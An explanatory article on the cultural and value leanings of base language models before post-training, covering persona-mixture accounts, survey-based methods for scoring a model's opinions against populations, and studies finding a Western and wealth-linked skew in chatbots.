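# Cultural and value priors of base models before post-training

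## What is a base model, and in what sense can it have values?

A base model is a large language model that has been trained on a vast collection of documents to predict text, but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini start out as base models. The finished chatbots have a well-known cultural bias. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five successive GPT models, and the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. This bias might come from the base model's training text or from the later training. The source matters in practice because some governments now build national assistants on models that foreign companies pretrained.

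### From text prediction to assistant

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This happens trillions of times. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

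Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a forum discussion requires some model of the participants' goals, temperaments and writing styles. They call these simulated characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more narrowly as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona if their values stay the same. A cultural persona is a coarser pattern of answers typical of a member of some population.

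Post-training is everything that comes afterwards to turn the predictor into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes it a convenient specimen. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage added 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion taught the model to handle long documents. Then came three kinds of post-training:

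- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired responses.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of responses where one is better. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own attempts and strengthens whatever scored well. In Olmo 3 many of the tasks were ones where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code.

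For the larger Olmo model, everything up to the finished base took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

The line between base models and assistants is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text before post-training, and a base model from 2025 differs somewhat in kind from one from 2020.

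Post-training changes some values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested the smaller Olmo 3 model at each training stage on nearly 44,000 queries that each set two values against each other. The ranking of values shifted most during SFT on ordinary assistant responses and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. The queries covered values such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, many of which rise and fall with the model's general readiness to refuse requests, so the result can't be applied to national cultures. It does show that a base model's values can't be inferred directly from those of the chatbot built on it.

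### A survey question with no respondent

Researchers need a record of people's values to say whose values a model resembles. Much of this research uses the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since the early 1980s. According to Tao and colleagues, it takes large representative samples in 120 countries and territories with over 90% of the world's population. Ronald Inglehart, the survey association's founder, and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to map each society on two axes.

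One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular-rational values and tracks how large a role religious doctrine plays. People in more secular societies are more willing to accept divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end prioritise economic and physical security, while those at the self-expression end plan their lives more independently of kin and are more tolerant of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The map is not neutral between these values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the movement of richer populations towards secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", which a respondent with traditional and survival values might well dispute.

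Psychologists use the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the populations they have studied most. Calling a model "WEIRD" means claiming that its answers are close to those populations' answers.

Suppose a researcher gives a base model the text "Question: Can divorce be justified? Answer:". A chatbot would reply, but a base model continues the document, and many documents could begin that way. The next words might be "Yes, if both partners agree", a verse of scripture, or the second question of a questionnaire. Researchers usually narrow this down by listing lettered options in the prompt and recording the probability the model assigns to each letter. These probabilities form an opinion distribution, which gives the share of answers that falls on each option, as a pollster would report it for a country.

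There are two reasons not to treat that distribution as the model's opinion, held with some degree of confidence. The first is that it depends partly on how the answer options are presented. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) shuffled the order and lettering of the options and found that both affected the models' choices on most survey questions. The bias towards the letter A persisted even in the larger models. Correcting for these effects is part of how researchers measure models' values.

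The other, more fundamental reason is that two continuations from a base model may come from quite different implied authors, such as a rural pastor and a law student, whereas a person who answers the same question twice is the same person both times. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model is not an individual and that every prompt draws out one perspective among many. They placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a music genre before each item of a values questionnaire. The choice of genre significantly changed the scores on nine of ten personal values, even though jazz or gospel should have no bearing on how much someone values tradition or security. The model was an early ChatGPT, already trained towards a single voice, so there is little reason to expect a base model to be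 more consistent.

### The value prior

If there is no single respondent, the natural alternative is a crowd. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a base model's output as a mixture over possible speakers. Their formula integrates over a continuum of hidden author states. With a finite list of personas c it becomes

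P(answer | prompt) = Σ over c of P(c | prompt) × P(answer | c, prompt)

Here P(c | prompt) is the weight of a persona, meaning the probability, given the prompt, that this sort of person is speaking. P(answer | c, prompt) is the probability that this persona would give a particular answer. *R²A* (2026) uses the same decomposition, calls the parts persona selection and persona realization, and notes that they describe behaviour and need not correspond to separate modules inside the model.

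An invented example shows how it works. Three personas call divorce justifiable 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. A base model gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its probability of "yes" is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68

Reversing the weights, so that the most conservative persona gets 0.7 and the most liberal 0.1, lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.32. Survey results from the two models would look as if they came from two different countries, even though both models contain the same personas and each persona answers as before.

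A base model's value prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different value-laden answers before the prompt or later training favours one culture. In the example, it is the 68%. The weights determine the model's default, the values it expresses when the prompt names no culture. The personas' own answers determine its range, the set of cultural personas it can reproduce accurately when prompted.

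Default and range can fail separately, and a test of one may miss a failure of the other. If the model represents the conservative persona poorly and has it answer "yes" 50% of the time instead of 20%, the default moves only from 68% to 71%, a change few surveys would detect. But if the prompt names that persona's country, so that the weights become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, an accurate model drops to about 25% "yes" while the faulty one stays above 51%. A model can also fail when the persona is perfectly accurate but the prompt doesn't shift enough weight onto it.

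Some direct evidence supports the mixture picture. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models assigned human replies about the same likelihood as their own output, while the tuned versions assigned their own output a much higher likelihood. This is consistent with the idea that tuning narrows a mixture of speakers to one. There is also evidence from inside the networks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for internal directions that correspond to character traits and found them within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. These directions remained largely effective for steering the model after post-training. The study covered four traits, none of them a national culture.

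We observe only the formula's total, so the personas are an inference. A 68% "yes" could equally come from a single persona who says "yes" 68% of the time. Also, when Kang and colleagues derive the match between base models and human speech, they assume a corpus that represents human speakers, and nobody has such a corpus for the world's population. The weight a base model gives each persona reflects who wrote the text, in which languages and how often it was copied, so people who write little online may get a tiny weight however numerous they are.

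Strictly speaking, the value prior is also an idealization. Kovač and colleagues argue that any use of a language model induces some perspective, since even the choice of language affects the values it expresses. In practice, a researcher can only try many prompts that look neutral and see which values persist across them.

### Knowing, defaulting, voicing, endorsing

Much of the confusion in discussions of "cultural bias" comes from treating four different things as one. A model may have information about a culture's norms, default to them unprompted, be able to speak convincingly as someone who holds them, or endorse them.

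A model can know a cultural fact but not give it by default. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, but when Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When the question mentioned Japan, it answered "green". Their paper, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, one of them a base model. Performance was usually more than ten percentage points higher when a question in English stated where the user lived than when a question in the local language only implied it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers about 80 models and 13 locales, adds that when a model does worse in a local language, the cause is often weak command of the language, which hides cultural knowledge the model has. A wrong answer in Burmese is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks facts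 about Myanmar.

Voicing a group's values is harder for a model than knowing them. A model might correctly report what share of Jordanians accept divorce and still produce a caricature when continuing text as a Jordanian. It can also fail to voice, on request, the values it expresses by default, so its default answers can be a poor guide to its personas. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's unprompted answers were only 0.20 units from Finland's position on the cultural map, but its answers were 2.43 units away when it was told to respond as an average person born and living in Finland.

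It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to endorse a value. Marks and colleagues consider it fraught to attribute beliefs or values to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the characters it simulates, just as a novelist's villain can have aims the novelist doesn't share. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) treats cultural patterns in output as regularities of behaviour, with no internalized beliefs behind them. The two views differ little for a base model, because it has no settled character that could endorse a value. A base model can still "have values" in the sense that it assigns higher probability to some value-laden answers than to others, which is enough for a comparison with populations to make sense.

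### What a country gets with a foreign base

A foreign base is a base model built in one country and fine-tuned for use in another. How much its contents matter depends on how much fine-tuning can add. The best-known position on this is the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

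"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested a 65-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on only 1,000 prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

If the hypothesis holds for values too, fine-tuning can change the weights in the mixture but can do little to change the personas themselves. Suppose a country fine-tunes a foreign base model. If the model already has an accurate persona of the country's people with a weight of 0.1, a modest dataset could make that persona the default. If the model has only a stereotype of them, fine-tuning would make it produce that stereotype more fluently and more often.

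That condition is far from certain. Zhou and colleagues wrote about knowledge, capabilities and formats, and had judges rate helpfulness, but they did not say whether values belong with knowledge and capabilities or with formats. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the lack of precise definitions even for "knowledge" and "capabilities", which lets supporters and critics argue past each other. Experiments have to test whether fine-tuning only selects from what the base model has already learned.

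Singapore's SEA-LION is one of two national language models in a S$70 million government programme, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. According to its developer's page for one version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), the team took Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued pretraining it on about 100 billion tokens from a corpus in seven languages of the region, including Burmese, Thai and Tamil. The team then post-trained the result on some eight million question-and-answer pairs. A national model of this kind therefore gets far more than a light change of format. This version's post-training used 8,000 times as many examples as LIMA's, and its continued pretraining used about as many tokens as Olmo 3's whole midtraining stage.

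The team may not have started from a true base model either. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3-32B has no released base version, so the Singaporean model presumably inherited some of Alibaba's post-training along with its pretraining. The starting model also changes between versions. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes another SEA-LION v4 built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. For a version from May 2026, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists no continued pretraining. The team started from a newer Qwen model and used distillation, which trains a model to match another's output probabilities, followed by model merging. The text for the distillation came from a Southeast Asian instruction dataset, but the probabilities came from a larger Qwen model, and the new model could have picked up any cultural lean in them.

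## How are a base model's values measured?

The standard method is to give the model an opinion poll question as text to complete, then compare the probability it assigns to each answer with the share of respondents who chose it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues developed this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models. Later studies that compare whole countries kept the basic procedure but changed the questions and the scoring.

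### From a survey question to a distribution

1. The researcher writes out the question, lists the answer options on lettered lines below it, and ends the text with "Answer:".
2. The researcher notes the probability the model gives to each option letter as the next token. Say that A, B, C and D get 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04.
3. The researcher discards all other tokens. In this example they hold the remaining 0.50, spread over line breaks, words such as "Yes" or "Well", and thousands of less likely continuations.
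4. The researcher normalizes the letters' probabilities, which means dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1. Dividing by 0.50 gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08.

As a formula, the model's share for option a is

D(a) = P(a | prompt) / Σ over options b of P(b | prompt)

A single run gives the model's whole distribution over the answer options without the model writing an answer, whereas a pollster would need hundreds of respondents. Santurkar and colleagues exclude the polls' "Refused" option from the calculation and report it separately, because a refusal does not fall on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all".

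Normalizing over the answer letters discards any probability the model gave to other text. Santurkar and colleagues report that the letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in models tuned on human feedback. A base model may therefore lose well over half of its probability at this step, while a chat model loses little. The discarded answers may also differ from those that remain. For example, the result would leave out a rural pastor who would have answered a question about divorce with a verse of scripture, but include a law student used to multiple-choice exams. Studies of base models should report the share of probability the letters held, because the normalized figures look the same whether it was 90% or 30%.

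Commercial models posed a smaller problem because OpenAI's service listed only the 100 most probable tokens at the time, and AI21's only 10, so an option letter could be missing. The researchers assigned a missing letter the highest probability it could have had, which slightly overstates the probability of rare answers.

### Scoring the match

Suppose that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people chose A, B, C and D. Santurkar and colleagues compare the two distributions by their 1-Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an amount of probability by one option costs that amount. In the example, 0.20 has to move from A to B, then 0.10 from B to C, and 0.02 from C to D, so W is 0.32. With N options the distance can't exceed N − 1, and the score is

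score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

In this example, the score is 1 − 0.32/3, or about 0.89. A perfect match scores 1, and a model's overall score is the average over all questions.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used a different comparison for their cross-national question set, GlobalOpinionQA. It rests on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average, M:

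JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a))

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no option in common. In the example it is 0.03, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.97. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) calculate similarity this way in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Durmus and colleagues instead refer to the Jensen–Shannon "distance", which normally means the square root of the divergence. Using the square root, the similarity in the example would be 0.83. Scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared without knowing what each team's code computed.

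Neither score isolates how much people disagree with each other. For that, Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, uses the dispersion ratio:

dispersion ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers for each question in each country, then averages the ratios. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, 0 means the model always gives the same answer, and anything above 1 means its answers vary more than people's do. If A to D count as 1 to 4, the ratio in the example is 0.97. A ratio of 0.5 means the model's answers have half the standard deviation of people's answers but only a quarter of the variance.

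It helps to score a few more invented models against the same people:

| Model's answers (A, B, C, D) | 1 − W/(N − 1) | 1 − JS divergence | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 0.60, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Equal guessing: 0.25 each | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| People's answers reversed: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Always A: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 |

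A model whose opinions are the reverse of everyone's gets a perfect dispersion ratio, so the ratio is of little use without a measure of how closely the model's answers match people's. The Wasserstein score doesn't distinguish that model from one that always picks A. It also counts every step on the scale as equal, though the gap between "Agree" and "Disagree" may matter more than the one between "Agree" and "Strongly agree".

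The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question to which everyone answers "A great deal". The divergence is the same for a model that always picks "A fair amount" as for one that always picks "Not at all", whereas on a four-point scale the Wasserstein score is 0.67 for the first and 0 for the second. The divergence is the better choice for options without an order, because there is no sensible number of steps between them. One GlobalOpinionQA item asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. In the survey, 86% of Jordanians called it unacceptable, while the most common answer among Americans, at 47%, was that it is not a moral issue.

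A model that ignores the question and gives every answer equal probability scores 0.83 on one measure and 0.96 on another. This is the most worrying case because some base models answer surveys almost at random. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Santurkar and colleagues provide a random-guessing baseline and comparisons between groups of people, such as how well Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change.

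Averages can also mislead, because dispersion ratios of 0 on one question and 2 on another average to a perfect 1. Any score that compares a model with "Nigeria" or "Germany" treats the country as a single distribution, which hides differences of opinion within it, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where the questions come from

Santurkar and colleagues built their question set, OpinionQA, from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits its panel through randomly chosen postal addresses and lends tablets to some households without internet access, so the human data in the comparison are about as good as polling data get. The researchers edited the questions lightly, making each readable on its own, splitting lists into separate questions, and dropping questions whose wording depended on an earlier answer.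 That left 1,498 questions, with answers broken down for 60 demographic groups by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

All the respondents live in the United States, so OpinionQA can show whether a model sounds more like an American churchgoer or an American atheist, but not which country's people it most resembles. Some items also fit a language model badly, such as the question of how many of the guns in the respondent's home are kept loaded. A base model has no home, so its probabilities for that item can only describe the person it infers wrote the text.

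GlobalOpinionQA covers many countries. Durmus and colleagues built it from 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS. For each country, the human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option. The team used a language model to sort the questions by topic, and most fell under "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries". A high score therefore reflects agreement on public affairs more than agreement on family or faith.

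Most of the survey questions also have answers from only a few countries, and country averages based on different questions are not comparable. Ryan and colleagues therefore picked the country with the most responses in each of seven regions (the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia) and kept only the questions that all seven had answered. That left 245 questions, less than a tenth of the set.

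Durmus and colleagues tested only one model, an assistant that Anthropic had already tuned. Their dataset has been more useful than their results for studying base models, because Ryan and colleagues later used it to test both base models and the assistants built from them.

### Other ways of asking

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but few people use language models to answer questionnaires. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a lean in a model's multiple-choice answers would also appear in conversation or free text.

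One alternative is to have the model simulate survey respondents. Ziaei wrote personas of about 60 words each for real WVS participants in 12 countries, giving their age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. The model then answered a survey question as each person, with a single number. Ziaei compared 10,000 of these answers with the participants' own. Because the prompt names the country, this method tests the range of views a model can simulate and shows little about the values it expresses by default.

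Ziaei's main runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and this affects how the dispersion ratio should be interpreted. In the four-option example, greedy decoding picks A every time and gives a ratio of 0, although the same model's probabilities give 0.97. The variety in Ziaei's data therefore has to come from differences between the personas. Yet personas predict answers poorly. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor that gave the average answer for each persona would reach a ratio of only about 0.31. A greedy model that reaches 1 must be exaggerating the differences between personas or reacting to irrelevant details, so it produces the right amount of disagreement but probably among the wrong people. Ziaei likewise suspects that some of the wide spread on a question about trust in religious institutions is noise.

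Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model that always gave the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time on Ziaei's questions, even though its answers would have no spread within each country. The study therefore reports both measures.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models, in four languages, to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic. GPT-3.5 labelled each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour with the real share in the World and European Values Surveys. The prompts named no country and hinted at a culture only through their language, so the method tests a model's default values. But it works only if a model follows instructions. The researchers dropped several Llama and Mistral models that didn't, or that replied in English whatever the language of the question,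 and a base model would be even less suitable.

Another approach is to ask open questions whose answers depend on an unnamed country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 such questions, including "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is the legal drinking age?". Annotators translated them into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages. A second model then reads each free-text reply and records which places' answers it contains. Some matches are coincidences (the dataset gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States), so the researchers subtract the rate at which the American answer would be right anyway. The method shows which country a model assumes without giving it a list of options. However, the questions are about facts, and a model that assumes an American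 setting may not share American views on moral questions such as divorce.

The last alternative drops questions and answers altogether and measures how probable a whole sentence is. The usual quantity is perplexity, which is lower for text that the model finds more predictable. For a sentence of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens))

Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions about countries from the web forum Reddit and wrote an answer template for each, such as "{country} has the best flag, in my opinion." They filled in the names of about 180 countries and ranked the countries by the perplexity of the resulting sentences. This method suits base models well because it doesn't use multiple-choice answers, where a model may be biased towards certain letters, or replies that need interpreting. But a sentence can be predictable for reasons unrelated to opinion.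 "France" is a more common word than "Turkmenistan", and dividing by the number of tokens corrects for a name's length but not for its rarity. The study also measured opinions about countries, not whose opinions a model resembles.

### Putting base and chat models on equal terms

To find out how post-training affects values, researchers need to give the same test to a base model and to the assistant made from it. But the assistant has learned to respond inside a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for where each speaker's turn starts and ends, and the base model has no such template.

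Ryan and colleagues gave base models and assistants the same plain text. It labels one speaker as a human and the other as an assistant, and begins the assistant's reply with "If I had to select one of the options, my answer would be" and an opening bracket, which makes a letter by far the most natural continuation. Durmus and colleagues had used nearly the same wording. Identical input removes one difference between the models but creates others. The assistants have to work outside their usual template, while the base model is completing a conversation with an AI assistant. A recent base model's pretraining data may include many such conversations, so its answers could reflect a chatbot persona more than the mixture of human authors that the researcher hoped to sample.

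A formatting problem can easily be mistaken for an effect of training. In another experiment by Ryan and colleagues, models had to guess a secret word from a transcript of a party game. The assistant version of Alibaba's Qwen did worse than its base model. The researchers checked the outputs and found that the assistant explained its guesses before giving them and ran past the ten-token limit. When they used its own chat template and raised the limit to 100 tokens, its results were much closer to those of the other assistants.

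Ziaei prompted each kind of model in its natural format. The base model got a short form to complete, with a profile, a question and a space for the answer, while the assistants got chat instructions to answer exactly as the person described would. Because the format changes along with the training, even though the content is the same, some of the difference between the base model and the first post-trained version could come from the prompt. There is no way to tell how much from this design.

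Mor-Lan and colleagues probably made the fairest comparison of base models and assistants so far, because they gave both the same examples in a format that suits each. They put three solved examples before each test question, a technique called few-shot prompting. The examples are questions about the sum of 2 and 2, the largest ocean, and the planet closest to the Sun. Their answers are the same everywhere, so they demonstrate the short-answer format without pointing to a particular country. The researchers translated them into every test language. For base models, they joined the examples and the question into one text that ends in "Answer:". For assistants, they entered the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, in each model's own template.

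Putting example questions and answers in the prompt would be harder for values. An example that answers an opinion question has to express some opinion, which may pull the model towards one culture. Examples from arithmetic or astronomy avoid that, but they make the prompt look like a quiz, implying that "Can divorce be justified?" has a correct answer. One could use opinion examples and vary the opinions at random, but this would require many more runs.

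Free-text tests also produce replies that can't be scored, from both base models and assistants. In Ziaei's study, the base model gave 12 unusable answers out of 10,000, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an assistant, gave 1,623. Ziaei excluded these. When Mor-Lan and colleagues questioned assistants without giving them examples, 18.2% of the replies contained neither a valid local answer nor the American one, with rates ranging from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew. An assistant that hedges a lot looks less biased towards the United States because it gives a definite answer less often. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores using only replies with a recognisable answer, and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Tests that compare the probabilities of answer letters have no unusable replies, because normalizing discards the probability the model assigns to anything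 other than those letters.

The language of the test also affects the result. Ziaei put every question in English, although many of the WVS participants had answered in other languages. A base model infers who is writing partly from the language, so English questions shift weight towards the personas common in English documents. Part of a Western lean measured this way therefore comes from the prompt. Translating the questions brings back the problem that some models have a weak command of the local language. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the results. These checks rule out bad wording, but the model may still understand the languages poorly.

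## What does the Western skew found in chatbots say about base models?

Many studies since 2023 have found a Western skew in language models, almost always in post-trained ones. The findings agree well enough to take seriously, but their implications for base models depend on how much of the skew post-training added, and few of the studies set out to measure that.

### The findings

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared a GPT model's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 responses from the model to each question. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest from the model's.

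For each nation, they first correlated people's average answers with the model's across all 262 survey variables to measure how well the model reproduces that nation's pattern of answers. They then correlated these scores with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The result, r = −0.70, is their best-known figure. It means that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in scores between nations (0.70² = 0.49).

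The same similarity scores correlated even more strongly with wealth, at 0.85 for both GDP per capita (on a log scale) and the UN's Human Development Index. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tested the five components of WEIRD together on GPT-3.5 Instruct. National income was the strongest predictor of how well the model matched a country. Being Western also predicted a closer match, while education, industry and democracy added nothing significant. The model represented East Asia and Russia fairly well, so "Western" is a slightly misleading name for the skew.

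All five GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested leaned towards self-expression values, which include support for gender equality. On the traditional–secular axis, the models varied with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. A newer map, in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), places answers given as a "typical person" in the Catholic European zone. The position therefore changes with the model and the method, but it has stayed in the West.

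The assistant that Durmus and colleagues tested answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers to questions in Russian were no closer to those of Russians than to those of Americans.

Chinese models have the Western skew too. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral concerns. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the skew only slightly.

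Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, report scores for individual models. They asked each model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option, then scored the match with the Wasserstein measure. These are the scores against Chinese respondents:

| Model | Developer's country | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
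|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3 70B | United States | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0.782 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 | 0.847 |

When asked in English, the American and Chinese models both average 0.81 in matching Chinese opinion, so coming from a Chinese company gave a model no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 matched Americans best, at 0.897. Asking in Chinese helped every model. This result is more hopeful for translation than that of Durmus and colleagues, though the models are newer and the questions were asked differently.

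Some countries rank high in lists of "closest countries" simply because their people's answers are near the world average. DeepSeek-R1's second-best match was Chile, but Liu and colleagues found that the average human distribution matched Chileans better than the model did. This may be why Latin American countries often appear in these lists.

A model can also be closer to Americans than to most other people and still answer quite unlike them. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Models tuned on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly than pretrained ones, so this near-certainty probably came from post-training. Atari and colleagues likewise found that their model was an outlier among human populations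 on some dimensions, even though the populations closest to it were WEIRD.

### Which of these models were base models?

None of the country comparisons clearly tested a base model, although several of the models have names that suggest they are base models.

| Study | Models | Training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | "GPT", through OpenAI's programming interface | Post-trained, if it was GPT-3.5 |
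| Tao and colleagues | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o | All post-trained |
| Durmus and colleagues | One Anthropic assistant | Post-trained |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Instruct | Post-trained |
| Liu and colleagues | The seven models above and Aya-23 | All post-trained |
| Haslett and colleagues | Ten Chinese and ten American models | Presumably post-trained |

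Atari and colleagues give no version number for their model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which tabulates studies that used the World Values Survey, lists it as GPT-3.5. Tao and colleagues' "GPT-3" was text-davinci-002, a later version of the original base model that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 Instruct continues plain text, as a base model does, but it had also been instruction-tuned.

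It is unclear whether *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested any base models. The study gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on many languages. GPT-3.5 was the most closely aligned with WEIRD countries and BLOOM the least. The two GPT models were post-trained, but the paper doesn't specify whether the other three were base or chat versions. Strictly speaking, BLOOM is a base model, since its developers called the instruction-tuned version BLOOMZ. However, the researchers also had BLOOM judge whether answers violated human rights charters and explain its verdicts, a task for which a tuned version would be the natural choice.

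If BLOOM was a base model, it differed from GPT-3.5 both in being trained on more varied text and in having had no post-training. Either difference could have made it less WEIRD. The less WEIRD models were also 2 to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some, for example, gave answers agreeing that "a husband should always know where his wife is". Companies train their assistants to avoid that sort of answer, so a model without this training might look less Western regardless of the text it was trained on.

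*Measuring the Machine* lists an older study that does concern a base model. In that 2021 work, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-3 rework texts whose values differed from mainstream American ones, and the model altered those values. This hints that an American lean existed before post-training. But the researchers judged the changes by reading the output and used the survey data only afterwards to help interpret them, so the study can't show how strong the lean was or which countries the model most resembled.

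### Post-training changes the values a model expresses

Suppose a chatbot's answers match Americans' better than Jordanians' by 0.10 on some similarity score. This gap is the sum of what the base model had and what each later stage added:

chatbot's gap = base model's gap + change in SFT + change in preference tuning + change in reinforcement learning

A test of the finished chatbot measures only the combined effect of pretraining and post-training. The base model might already have had the whole gap, or none of it, or a gap of 0.15 that post-training reduced. Attributing the skew to pretraining would be reasonable if the changes from post-training were small, or if they were known and could be subtracted.

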